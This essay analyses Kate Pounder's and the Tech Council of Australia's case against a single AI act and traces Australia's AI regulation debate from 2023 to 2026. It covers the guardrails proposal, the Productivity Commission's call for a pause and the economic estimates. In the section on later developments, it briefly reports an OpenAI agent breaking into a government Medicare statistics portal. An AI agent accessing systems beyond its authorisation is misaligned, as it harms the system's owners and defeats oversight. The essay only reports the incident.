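# Kate Pounder on interoperable, proportionate AI rules for Australia, 2023 to 2025

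## Kate Pounder and the decision Australia faced

Kate Pounder is an Australian technology policy specialist. She was the founding chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, the tech sector's main industry body, and later worked on Australian policy for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. She held both jobs for part of the period from 2023 to 2025, when the Australian government was deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence. Pounder wanted the government to build on existing laws and fill the gaps in them, without passing a single AI act, and to keep the resulting rules compatible with those of other countries. The plan the government published in December 2025 came close to this, but the government changed its approach in 2026.

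### Her career

Before she became a consultant, Pounder spent 15 years in technology policy jobs, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors. She worked for the Australian Industry Group (an employers' association), the research institute National ICT Australia, the broadcaster Network Ten and the federal government. She then spent three years at the consultancy McKinsey & Company and two and a half at AlphaBeta, a small analytics firm, until Accenture bought it. She stayed on at Accenture for sixteen months as a managing director. Those figures come from *Technology Council of Australia names Kate Pounder as inaugural CEO* (2021), which describes her as a director of AlphaBeta, while Powerhouse, the Sydney museum that later made her a trustee, describes her as a partner.

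Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire* gives her a larger part, describing AlphaBeta as a company she and Andrew Charlton built and sold. Charlton went into politics and became assistant minister for the digital economy. He spoke in that role at an OpenAI event in Sydney, where he pointed Pounder out to the audience as a former colleague. A minister working on AI law had therefore known Pounder long before she represented OpenAI, though their shared past is no evidence that either changed the other's mind on the subject.

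Pounder ran the Tech Council from its start in mid-2021 until 2 February 2024, according to Information Age. When she left, Ed Husic, the industry minister who had opened the government's consultation on AI in 2023, thanked her in *Statement on Kate Pounder* for "tireless advocacy on behalf of the tech sector". He also credited her with an influential role in the government's target of 1.2 million tech-related jobs by 2030. By July 2025 she was OpenAI's "Australian policy liaison", in Capital Brief's words.

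### The Tech Council and its members

Alex McCauley, who had run the start-up lobby StartupAUS, created the Council in 2021 with 25 founding members, including Atlassian, Canva, Afterpay, several venture capital firms, and the Australian arms of Google, Microsoft and Stripe. According to InnovationAus, the Council's constitution requires at least half of the member companies to be Australian. It limits board seats to the founders, chief executives and chairs of member companies, partners at member venture capital firms, and a few independent directors. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, became chair of the Council, and Pounder sat on the eight-member board as chief executive. By the time Pounder left, the Council had more than 160 members.

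Pounder said the industry needed such a body because companies as large as Canva and Atlassian had belonged to no advocacy group while technology was forcing governments to rewrite their regulatory frameworks (Griffith, *Atlassian, Canva, Afterpay in tech council push*).

Members of such a broad group have different interests in AI law. Google and Microsoft develop large AI models, so duties on developers would directly affect them. Most other members are more likely to build products on another company's model, so duties on whoever deploys AI would affect them. Members that sell abroad also have a reason to want Australian rules that match foreign ones. All of these companies could accept "build on existing laws" as a position, which may be part of its appeal to an industry body.

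The Tech Council of Australia's *Our Members* states that member companies can join the subcommittees that work on policy submissions and that they vote on the Council's position on key issues. Companies must also accept the Council's policy priorities to join. These are the current terms, and those of 2023 may have differed in detail. Still, a chief executive of such a body who comments on a government paper is giving a view that the members have helped to shape. Pounder may have fully believed that view, but her public statements as chief executive cannot by themselves show how much of it was hers.

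The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which proposed mandatory guardrails for AI, also used the Council's work. It included an estimate from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council that generative AI could add between $45 billion and $115 billion to the Australian economy.

### Three designs for AI law

Three terms recur in the Australian debate.

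A technology-neutral law applies whatever technology a person or business uses. Australian consumer law, for example, forbids shops from misleading customers, so a false claim about a washing machine breaks the law whether it comes from a salesman, a leaflet or a chatbot.

Proportionate, risk-based regulation places heavier duties on uses of AI that are likely to cause more harm. Parcel-screening software would face few duties or none, while a surgical robot would face many. Both examples come from the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024).

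A gap analysis is a review of existing laws to find AI harms they do not cover. For example, if someone uses AI to fake a video of a well-known doctor recommending a pill, it may be unclear whether the ban on misleading conduct applies to the person who made the video. People who wrote to the government in 2023 raised similar doubts about at least ten bodies of law.

The government could regulate AI in three broad ways. To see how they differ, imagine that a company buys software to rank job applicants, and the software marks down older women.

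Under the option of **existing laws alone**, Parliament passes nothing new. The employer is already liable for discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program did the ranking, and regulators publish guidance on how the old law applies to the new tool. Regulators can also enforce old laws against new technology. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), an overview from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, lists rulings that Australia's privacy regulator made under a 1988 privacy act against the retailers Bunnings and Kmart over facial recognition in their stores.

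The Department named several weaknesses in existing law. Many Australian laws put duties on the business that uses an AI system but few on the company that developed it, so the maker of the ranking software might not be held responsible. The laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened. Each regulator also has its own powers and penalties, so protection varies between sectors.

One option is to amend existing laws where they fall short. The government would do the gap analysis, and Parliament would change each law found to have gaps. Discrimination law might require ranking software to be tested before use, and separate amendments would cover fields such as medicine and finance. The Department considers that this approach keeps laws businesses and regulators already know, lets government learn as it goes, and spares companies that work in one sector from having to follow two sets of rules.

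The Department also thought this approach would probably be slow and uneven. Agencies could define the same AI system differently, and some might never do the work because they lacked staff or technical skill. A duty to prove a product safe before sale could be added only to laws that already allow for such duties, such as the law on medical devices. A company working in several sectors could face more requirements than under a single law.

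A **standalone AI act** would apply across the economy, as the European Union's AI Act does. It would define high-risk AI once, put duties on both the developer of the ranking software and the employer, and have its own means of enforcement. The EU's law counts recruitment systems as high-risk. A standalone act would also cover the gaps between sectors, where piecemeal amendment is weakest. The drawback is that the employer would answer to both the AI act and discrimination law for the same decision.

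The Department also put forward a hybrid. Framework legislation would set out the definitions and duties once, and Parliament would then amend existing laws so that existing regulators could enforce those duties. This would create a new AI law without a new AI regulator, so the second and third designs are not sharply distinct.

Some phrases that Pounder and others used do not help to choose between the designs. Nearly everyone who responded in 2023 accepted a risk-based approach, including people who wanted an AI act. Interoperable rules, meaning national rules compatible enough with other countries' rules and standards that a company does not face conflicting demands, also had support on both sides. The Department drew its guardrails partly from the EU's act and a Canadian bill so that they would fit with foreign law. For a company selling into Europe, an Australian copy of the EU's act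 might be the most interoperable choice.

The main disagreement was over how far Australia could rely on laws that apply only after harm occurs, and whether its regulators would close the gaps without a new statute requiring them to. In its interim response, the government reported that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI act. It also said there that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent AI harms, and it worried most about harms that are hard or impossible to reverse. A rejected job applicant can sue and perhaps be compensated, but a lawsuit cannot undo an injury caused by a faulty diagnostic system.

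### Five government steps, and what came after

- **June 2023:** The government published a discussion paper asking whether existing rules were fit for AI, which Husic, in *Safe and responsible AI*, announced.
- **January 2024:** In its interim response to the submissions, the government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI.
- **September 2024:** The Department proposed ten mandatory guardrails and three legal routes for imposing them.
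- **August 2025:** The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, called in an interim report for a pause on the guardrails.
- **December 2025:** The government released its National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws and drops the mandatory guardrails.

Pounder led the Tech Council during the first two of these steps and left about two weeks after the interim response came out. She was no longer there when the guardrails proposal appeared, and she had joined OpenAI by the time of the Productivity Commission's report.

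The December 2025 plan builds on existing laws, to be amended where needed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on regulation, calls those laws "largely technology-neutral". It asks regulators to report gaps to a new AI Safety Institute, which makes gap analysis an ongoing task. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a law firm's briefing, concluded that there would be no standalone AI act.

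That position lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026 the government set up an office to design and legislate a mandatory national standard, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The law firm White & Case, in *Australian AI Update*, called the change a reversal and expected legislation in early 2027. Ministers were also still working on the older laws. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues said they would consult on privacy reform and consider options in consumer law. They also announced a new duty of care for AI companies.

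In November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an AI safety regulator. An OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and the company did not tell the government until September. The Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026) reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* that the regulator would enforce legislated standards on every company that offers frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, in Australia. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that the rules will be part of a coming AI law. A law aimed at frontier companies would be narrower than the EU's act, which also covers ordinary businesses that use AI in high-risk ways. Even so, Australia is now heading for AI-specific legislation, which Pounder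 had argued against.

### Evidence of her own view

Three kinds of evidence bear on what Pounder herself thought, and they do not carry equal weight.

Pounder's own quoted words are the best evidence. They show what she was willing to say publicly under her own name, although for most of the period she was speaking as somebody's representative. They are evidence only of what they specifically cover. Asked about her new job, she told Capital Brief that OpenAI should contribute to policy reviews and that it was important that "Australian decision makers get to question them directly". This is a view about who should take part in the debate, and it does not show whether she still opposed an AI act in 2025.

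Tech Council documents from her time in charge show the organisation's position. She sat on its board and answered for its work, so it is reasonable to suppose she at least accepted what it published. The documents cannot show where she would have gone further than the members, or less far. Council statements after 2 February 2024 are not evidence of her view. Ryan Black, the head of policy, ran the Council as acting chief executive for some months, and iTnews' *Former Afterpay, Uber exec lands at the TCA* gave mid-June 2024 as the expected start date for his successor, Damian Kassabgi.

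OpenAI documents from the period when she worked for the company are the weakest evidence of her own views, because they show what OpenAI wanted from Australia. A policy liaison might have drafted such a paper, commented on it or only delivered it to a minister's office, and an outsider cannot tell which unless the paper names her. If OpenAI asked in 2025 for something Pounder had asked for in 2023, the company had come to hold her earlier position, but only her own words could show whether she still held it.

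## Her 2023 case against a single AI act

On 1 June 2023, the day the government published its discussion paper, Pounder said in a statement for the Tech Council of Australia that it was time to start discussing "whether stronger governance regimes are needed". She called it a common misconception that AI was unregulated in Australia, since laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection, intellectual property and workplace safety already applied to it. She welcomed Husic's plan to assess those laws before looking for gaps. She said any intervention should be proportionate and risk-based, and that the question mattered as much to businesses deciding whether to invest as to consumers.

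That statement did not rule out an AI act, but within five months the Council had told both the federal government and a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry that a single act would be a mistake.

### Gaps in privacy and copyright

While the federal consultation was still open, Pounder told Digital Nation, in *What gaps need to be addressed for AI regulation*, that regulatory gaps would appear where the technology had created uses that lawmakers had not contemplated. Her main example was privacy. She said Australia had not properly updated its privacy act in years and that the act was out of line with practice elsewhere. She argued that AI needs accurate and fair data, so it would be harder to expect good results without a sound privacy regime.

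Her other example was copyright. Lawmakers designed copyright around scarcity and the need to reward creators, she said, and AI was "almost totally flipping the economics of that equation". She argued that anyone who cared about fair and representative AI should not want the law to put diverse training data out of reach.

Bringing privacy law up to foreign standards would probably give companies more duties, but the Council worried that copyright law might already be too strict. According to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, the Council told the federal government that Australia's copyright regime was "amongst the most stringent in the world" and unclear about generative AI. This might stop companies from training models in Australia and leave Australian culture and language out of models they trained elsewhere. The Council asked for more consultation on whether to reform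 the law. Google, one of its members, had already complained that Australian law had no exception allowing tech companies to mine websites to train AI.

Pounder's argument explains why developers want varied material, but it does not settle whether they should pay for it, because they could also get access through a licence.

### From June to October

The government took submissions until 4 August and received more than 500, according to the Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). In its submission, the Tech Council of Australia called a single act "counter productive" and said the EU's was the wrong model for Australia. The Council made the same case at greater length in October, in its *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). Some sentences in the two submissions are almost identical. In the federal one, the Council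 warned that AI-specific rules, combined with tighter copyright, "would risk driving capability and investment offshore", and in the state one it changed "offshore" to "out of the state".

The submissions are firmer on an AI act than Pounder was in June. She had supported a review of existing law before any decision, but the submissions ruled out a single AI act while that review was still going on. In July, Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia's *Australia’s Generative AI opportunity* (2023) still allowed for "bespoke regulation", and advised governments to look for gaps first to find out whether they needed rules specific to generative AI. The July advice and the submissions do not strictly conflict, though, because a rule on generative AI is narrower than an economy-wide act.

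Part of the difference may come from the format, since a submission has to take a position, while a statement issued on the day a discussion paper is released can simply welcome the process. The October submission also described the gaps in existing law more frankly than Pounder had in June.

The Council rejected an AI act in documents it issued under Pounder's leadership, but she did not reject one herself in either the June statement or the Digital Nation interview. She came closer in January 2024, when she said that specialist regulators should be left to do their jobs, as SmartCompany reported.

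### What the Council argued

In October, the Council started from the view that two layers of law already covered AI. The first was the technology-neutral laws Pounder had listed in June, to which the Council added competition law and company directors' duties. The second was the work of specialist regulators in fields such as medical products, food and finance.

It then conceded several gaps. Regulators had not made clear how existing laws applied to AI or how they would enforce them. Responsibility was unsettled among the developers, data suppliers, deploying businesses and users in the supply chain. Australia had no body to coordinate AI policy, so agencies might impose inconsistent requirements. Privacy and copyright law were out of date. The Council also thought governments arguably lagged behind companies in managing their own use of AI.

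Regulators can close some of these gaps with guidance alone. Responsibility along the supply chain may need legislation, because only Parliament can create new duties. The Council accepted "targeted review and reform" where a gap was genuine, and wanted any new duties added to existing statutes.

It also opposed a single AI regulator, which it said would lead to "siloed expertise and capability loss". If one agency hired the few people who understood AI, the regulators of medicine, finance and food would have less reason to learn about it, even though AI would appear in everything they supervised. The federal submission instead proposed a temporary or permanent body of technical, legal, academic and industry experts to help each regulator interpret the law it already enforced. The Council suggested a possible national model in New South Wales, which had a chief data scientist and a framework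 for checking government AI projects.

Such a body could teach a regulator how a hiring tool works, but it could not fine anyone or help where no regulator had the power to act.

### The comparison with manufacturing

The Council compared AI to manufacturing to explain why one act would not work. Manufacturers make products with very different risks, and Australia has no single act to govern them all. The Council saw AI as the 21st-century equivalent, a varied set of techniques that companies would use to make products for almost every business and household. The risks of an AI tool for internal office work had little in common with those of one used in surgery or policing.

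The comparison works well for finished products. An AI specialist who didn't know medicine would miss a lot when checking a diagnostic tool. But manufacturing also has general rules. The Council gave the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission as an example of a specialist regulator, yet the Commission oversees the safety of consumer products from many industries. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defective product whatever it makes. The Department later pointed out that AI developers had few comparable duties.

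The comparison is weakest for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The same model can screen job applicants, draft contracts and answer medical questions. In their July report, Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia themselves described such models as a platform on which others build applications. A flaw in the model can therefore affect products in many sectors, and each sector's regulator would see only its own part of the problem. The nearest equivalent in manufacturing is an industrial input, and Australia has separate laws for some of those, including a national law on the industrial chemicals used in paints, plastics and other products.

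EU lawmakers dealt with the problem by adding a chapter on general-purpose models to their act. It regulates the models by what they can do, while the rest of the act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). OpenAI, where Pounder later worked, also went further than the Council on this point in 2023. It recommended that governments develop registration and licensing requirements for future foundation models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's survey of the federal submissions (2023). In its October submission, the Council pointed to voluntary work by the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded.

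This is a gap in the Council's case, but a narrow law on the most capable models could fill it without an act that also covered hiring software and parcel scanners.

### What its critics wanted

Other groups asked the government for binding rules and stronger enforcement. The consumer group CHOICE, in its *Submission to the DISR*, wanted an AI commissioner who could seek civil and criminal penalties and intervene in markets where consumers were suffering significant harm. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, wanted regulation in place of voluntary principles and a ban on uses that posed an unacceptable risk. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* advised against both voluntary rules and co-regulation, in which industry and government share the job of regulating.

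Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society said that some harms from AI had no legal remedy, as HSF Kramer reported. They also asked who would decide how risky a system was, since some companies would have a reason to rate their own products as safe. With colleagues at the University of Melbourne, they wanted developers to look for risks during design.

The Council had answers to most of these points. It opposed "wide-scale blanket bans or moratoria" and wanted regulators to concentrate on higher-risk uses, such as facial recognition and government services that deal with the public. It proposed the expert body instead of a commissioner. Its answer on checks before release was to list methods that leading companies already used, including risk assessments, outside audits and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

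That last answer is the weakest, because it shows that companies can test their products before release, while the critics were worried about companies that would not. For those companies, the Council could point only to existing laws, many of which apply after harm has occurred.

Industry and its critics shared some views in the consultation. The Law Council of Australia wanted a more precautionary approach, with new targeted legislation where existing laws fell short, but it also opposed a comprehensive AI act. The Business Council of Australia thought that laws applicable to AI largely existed already and that the task was to understand their scope. Atlassian, a founding member of the Tech Council, suggested a mix of "hard" and "soft" law and a traffic-light system for ranking risks.

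### The estimate of $45 billion to $115 billion

The Council gave the New South Wales inquiry an estimate of generative AI's yearly value by 2030 to show how much was at stake. The estimate came from the Council's July report with Microsoft, which sells generative AI, and both organisations had an interest in a large number.

The analysts began with a database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They judged that generative AI could automate 22% of the average worker's hours and help with another 22%. They then estimated how much automation would raise a worker's hourly output, using the formula *xt* / (1 − *x*(1 − *t*)), where *x* is the share of hours AI automates and *t* is the share of those hours the worker puts to other use. If AI takes over 10% of the hours and the worker reuses 90% of that time, output per hour rises by about 9%. The analysts multiplied the increase by the value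 of each worker's output and by the number of workers in the occupation.

The analysts then added two smaller amounts. For the first, they valued the hours in which AI helps a worker at a 20% wage premium, a figure from earlier research by AlphaBeta, Pounder's old firm. For the second, they credited Australia with about 2.3% of a future world market in generative AI software, because Australia had that share of the world's largest start-ups.

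The range comes from the speed of adoption, which the analysts modelled on the spread of the internet in Australia. In the slow case, businesses use AI for 13% of the suitable hours by 2030, which gives $45 billion. At 21% the figure is $75 billion, and at 33% it is $115 billion.

None of these cases compares Australia with and without an AI act. The estimate is a reason to want businesses to adopt AI, but it doesn't show that an act would slow adoption. Regulation might speed it up. The July report cited research in which only a third of Australians trusted AI, and the UTS Human Technology Institute's *HTI Submission to the DISR Discussion Paper* endorsed the view that good regulation builds the trust an economy needs to benefit from the technology. Pounder had said something similar in June, when she called for AI to be "safe, trusted and responsible".

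The analysts also assumed that generative AI in 2030 would be about as capable as it was in 2023. That assumption has already proved wrong, and it may have made the estimate too low.

### Compatible with foreign rules, without copying them

The Council's case for interoperable rules began with Australia's small home market, which means its technology companies have to sell abroad to grow. Many already measure themselves against global standards, which makes it easier for them to enter foreign markets and reassures foreign investors. An unusual Australian requirement would add to their costs without helping them sell anywhere else.

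The Council therefore wanted governments to draw on existing technical standards. It named several from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, on AI terminology, risk management and corporate governance. It also pointed to the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Standards Australia had already adopted an ISO/IEC document on bias in AI. A company can apply such standards in any country, whatever form that country's law takes.

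The October submission also cites the EU's AI Act, in a footnote, as one of several examples showing that a risk-based approach "aligns with international approaches". The others include Britain's "pro-innovation" approach and Singapore's model framework. Citing the EU act is consistent with the Council's rejection of an EU-style act, because the Council wanted Australia to share the principle that riskier uses deserve stricter oversight but choose its own kind of law. The weakness is that governments can agree on that principle and still impose quite different duties.

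Suppose that an Australian company sells software that ranks job applicants in Australia, the EU and the United States.

In Australia, the company's customers must obey discrimination and privacy law, and the company must not mislead them about what the software does. The company's own responsibility for a biased ranking is less clear, one of the gaps the Council conceded. The Council's examples of high-risk uses did not include hiring, although it said the list was incomplete.

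Hiring software counts as high-risk in the EU, and both the company and the employers who buy from it would have duties under the AI Act. The Act was still a draft when the law firm Corrs described it in 2023.

In the United States the company must follow federal discrimination law and then check the rules in each state where it has customers.

Under the Council's approach, the company could test its software for bias once, against an international standard, and use the results in all three markets. If Australia wrote its own test with its own definition of bias, the company would have to test again. If Australia copied the EU's duties exactly, the company would face almost no extra work, because it would already meet them in Europe. The extra work would fall on companies that sell only in Australia or the United States. Interoperability is therefore a good argument against rules unique to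 Australia, but it is a weak argument against having an AI act.

Both foreign regimes have since changed. The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, but the European Parliament briefing now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. EU governments gave final approval to the changes in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that the EU had mostly gained time.

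Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards that the act relies on. This is also awkward for the Council's approach, because the EU presumes compliance with the act only for companies that follow these European standards. A bias test to an ISO/IEC standard may therefore be useful preparation but not enough.

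The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. President Trump had warned the states not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to the American network ABC News in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The dispute over whether the federal government can override those laws continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described one privacy group's campaign against every such attempt.

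If Australia had copied the EU's draft in 2023, it would have had to keep amending its copy, and there was no single American law to copy. This supports the Council's preference for common standards over any one country's statute, though standards cannot remove the differences in what each market legally requires. For the hiring company, the cheapest Australian rule would accept the tests it already does for Europe. The company would save the same amount whether Parliament put that rule in an AI act or added it to discrimination law.

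## The mandatory guardrails proposal, 2024 to 2025

The government's interim response to the 2023 submissions, published on 17 January 2024, concluded that existing law did not deal sufficiently with the risks of AI, particularly in high-risk uses and frontier models. The Tech Council of Australia had conceded that the law had gaps, but wanted to close them within existing statutes. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, the government now thought a response specific to AI might be necessary, because the speed and scale of AI made some harms worse and a few irreversible.

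The government gave three examples of high-risk settings that might need mandatory guardrails: software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend, software that judges whether a person suits a job, and software that drives a car. According to the law firm Mallesons' briefing *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024), the government had not decided whether to amend existing laws or write new ones, or whether developers of frontier and general-purpose models should have duties of their own. In the meantime, it promised a voluntary safety standard and a temporary group of expert advisers.

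### Pounder's reply

Pounder spoke to SmartCompany for the Council the same day. She supported the voluntary standards and offered to help write them. She called it "pretty sensible" to treat AI in accounting software differently from AI in a medical device or a car. For medical products, she wanted health experts to help decide on the right tests, "perhaps not just setting it through a general standard". She said regulators in such fields had dealt with new technology for decades and were "really good at it".

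SmartCompany, paraphrasing her, also reported that she wanted industry expertise on the advisory group and thought new laws might be unnecessary where current systems worked.

Her other theme was growth. She said President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had measures for "spurring innovation" as well as managing risk, and she urged the Australian government to go ahead with an AI investment plan it was considering. The order also created reporting obligations for highly capable models, as Mallesons noted, so praising it did not commit Pounder to a purely voluntary system.

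In the quotations that SmartCompany published, Pounder neither accepted nor rejected mandatory guardrails and did not discuss frontier models. She objected to a general standard as the only source of rules for medical products. Her objection does not rule out a general standard that applies alongside the specialist rules.

### The medical device under three designs

A bowel-screening tool shows how much the choice of law would matter. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later used such a tool as an example, because differences in diet between countries can bias its data. Suppose a company trains its tool on patients overseas and sells it to Australian clinics, where it misses some cancers.

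Under existing law, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the medical regulator, oversees the tool and already imposes safety obligations before a product goes on sale. Its staff are also most likely to ask whether the overseas patients resemble Australian ones. Pounder's argument is strong here. The regulator reviewed its legislation in 2025 and found it "largely appropriate" for AI, though terms such as "manufacturer" might need amending, according to the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). That could matter if the company built the tool on another firm's model and a clinic then adjusted it, since the law would have to specify which of the three was the manufacturer.

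A general guardrail would require the company to test the tool, manage its risks and keep records. Much of this would repeat what the medical regulator already requires. But the guardrail could also require the developer of the underlying model to share information with the toolmaker, or give patients a way to challenge a result. Health experts could keep their role if Parliament wrote the duty to test into medical law and left the medical regulator to decide what counts as a good test of a bowel cancer tool.

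A standalone AI act would be least useful for this product. The company might have to prove compliance twice, unless the act accepted the medical regulator's assessment. An act would be more useful for software that affects patients without being a medical device, such as a booking system that keeps putting one group of patients last.

Now suppose a patient describes the symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot instead of visiting the clinic. The medical regulator deals with products intended for medical use, but the developer offers the chatbot for almost anything. The consumer regulator could pursue a misleading claim about the chatbot, but would have little basis for judging its medical advice. The developer might face no duty to test that advice before release. Pounder's reason for trusting the specialists doesn't apply here, because no regulator has decades of experience with a product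 like this.

### What the government proposed in September 2024

The Department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) set out the government's plan for ten guardrails, which would apply to both the developers of high-risk AI and the organisations that deploy it. Both groups would have to set up an accountability process, manage risks, govern their data, test and monitor their systems, and make human control possible. They would also have to tell people when AI was involved, let them challenge the outcome, share information along the supply chain, keep records, and certify that they complied.

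The government released its Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside the paper, and nine of the ten guardrails were almost the same in both. The voluntary
 standard replaced the other guardrail, on certification, with one on consulting the people affected by an organisation's systems. The kind of voluntary standard Pounder had welcomed in January had therefore become the draft of a binding one, and her earlier support does not show what she thought of the binding version.

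The Department proposed two ways AI could be classed as high-risk. For AI with known or foreseeable uses, an organisation would consider the possible harm to people's rights, their health and safety, their legal position, particular groups, and society as a whole, and how severe and widespread that harm might be. The bowel-screening tool would probably be classed as high-risk because of the possible harm to people's health.

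The other route was for advanced general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources feared that a harm might become foreseeable only when it was too late to prevent. It asked whether to identify these models by the amount of computation involved, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 operations as possible thresholds. A computing threshold is easy to check but is a weak measure of what a model can do. The Department also asked about using a scientific panel instead.

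The Department left open whether to put these duties into existing laws, framework legislation or an Australian AI act.

Pounder had left the Tech Council of Australia seven months earlier, so its response to the proposals was not hers. In its *TCA Summary*, a briefing for members, the Council supported the release of the proposals and favoured options that drew on the expertise of established regulators. It also wanted to know whether the company or somebody else would decide if a system was high-risk.

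### The Senate committee's case for an act

A Senate committee on AI favoured a standalone act. It rejected adapting existing laws one by one, which it thought would produce inconsistent rules and let some rights "fall through the cracks". Parliament would also have to keep revising many statutes as the technology changed. The committee saw merit in framework legislation and accepted that an act could duplicate existing duties, but it considered consistent coverage more important than avoiding duplication.

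It also wanted the law to list general-purpose models as high-risk, partly because of how their developers had answered its questions. When senators asked Google which of 28 products had supplied user data for training, the company replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. Evasive answers are a good reason to make companies disclose more about their training data, but a weaker reason to apply all ten guardrails to every general-purpose model, however modest.

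The committee wrote that arguments for adapting existing law came particularly from the big technology companies, but its own evidence was more mixed. Parliament of Australia records that the public broadcaster SBS doubted the need for an AI act, and that the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, wanted to adapt existing laws where appropriate and add specific regulation where gaps remained.

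### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

The Productivity Commission had opposed a standalone act since at least October 2024. Its submission on the guardrails, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), warned that an act would overlap with other laws and that courts would have to settle its scope. The Commission was still prepared to consider framework legislation at that stage. For general-purpose models, it preferred to wait and deal with real risks as they emerged.

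In the submission, the Commission also wanted governments to judge an AI system's risk by comparing it with what people would have without it, rather than with perfection. A screening tool that misses some cancers may still help a remote town with no specialist, but the same error rate could be unacceptable in a city hospital, where the tool might replace a good specialist.

The Commission went further in August 2025. Its interim report on data and digital technology recommended that the government complete its gap analyses, treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort, and pause work on the mandatory guardrails, according to *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Allens.

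The Commission explained its reasoning at length in the final report that December. It said an agency should ask how people use AI in its field, how much this adds to existing harm, and whether existing rules cover the extra harm. If they do not, the agency should first try better guidance and enforcement, then changes to existing law. Any new law should be technology-neutral if possible. The Commission's example was a 2024 change to the criminal code, which made it an offence to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images were real or AI-generated.

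It accepted that general law is not always enough. Australia has technology-specific design rules for imported cars, for example, because general law could not deal adequately with the danger of a defective vehicle. Supporters of the guardrails could argue that high-risk AI needs specific rules for much the same reason.

The Productivity Commission argued that the guardrails took no account of existing law, might catch common tools such as ChatGPT, and regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping when the aim should be to prevent harm. The last argument is the least persuasive. Medical regulation also relies on process rules, as the Commission noted when it warned of duplication, and few people would want to sell a screening tool without them.

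The Commission also worried that uncertainty about future rules was holding back investment. One of its witnesses, the accounting software company MYOB, wanted to know what would happen to the guardrails and when, which a pause with no end date would have left unclear.

### Where the $116 billion comes from

Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reported the call for a pause alongside the interim report's estimate that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over the next decade. The estimate equals about 4.3% of Australia's yearly output, so it is the increase in yearly output after ten years, not a total for the decade.

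The calculation starts from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the productivity gain in that activity. The Commission kept his assumption that AI could help with 20% of tasks. It then assumed that using AI would be profitable for 70% of those tasks, the average of 50% for custom-built systems and 90% for ready-made ones. On these assumptions, AI would affect 14% of economic activity.

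To estimate the gain on each task, the Commission started with a 21.5% saving in labour. It assumed that in half of cases AI would also save equipment and office space, for a gain of 21.5%. In the other half AI would save only labour, which accounts for 53% of output, so the gain would be 11.4%. The average is about 16.4%.

Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a 2.3% increase in multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Dividing that by labour's 53% share gives a 4.3% rise in output per worker, or $116 billion.

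The result depends heavily on the 70%. Acemoglu used 23%, based on the cost of computing in 2022, and the change roughly triples the estimate. The Productivity Commission had good reasons for the higher figure, since computing was becoming cheaper and many firms could share one product. The estimate may even be too low, because most of the Commission's evidence on labour savings came from older models.

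The Commission estimated what AI might add to the economy, but not how much of that gain a mandatory testing regime would prevent. It also did not subtract the cost of injuries, fraud or discrimination involving AI. The $116 billion estimate is therefore a reason to care about getting regulation right, but it provides little evidence about whether the guardrails were wrong.

### Comparison with the Tech Council's 2023 case

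The Commission's position in 2025 resembles the one the Tech Council took under Pounder in 2023, although the two differ on several points.

| Issue | Tech Council, 2023 | Productivity Commission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Existing laws and specialist regulators | Existing laws and specialist regulators |
| Gaps in the law | Targeted review and reform | Gap analyses first, then changes to existing law |
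| Economy-wide AI act | A mistake | A last resort |
| General-purpose models | Pointed to voluntary work by developers | Objected to treating all models above a threshold as high-risk |
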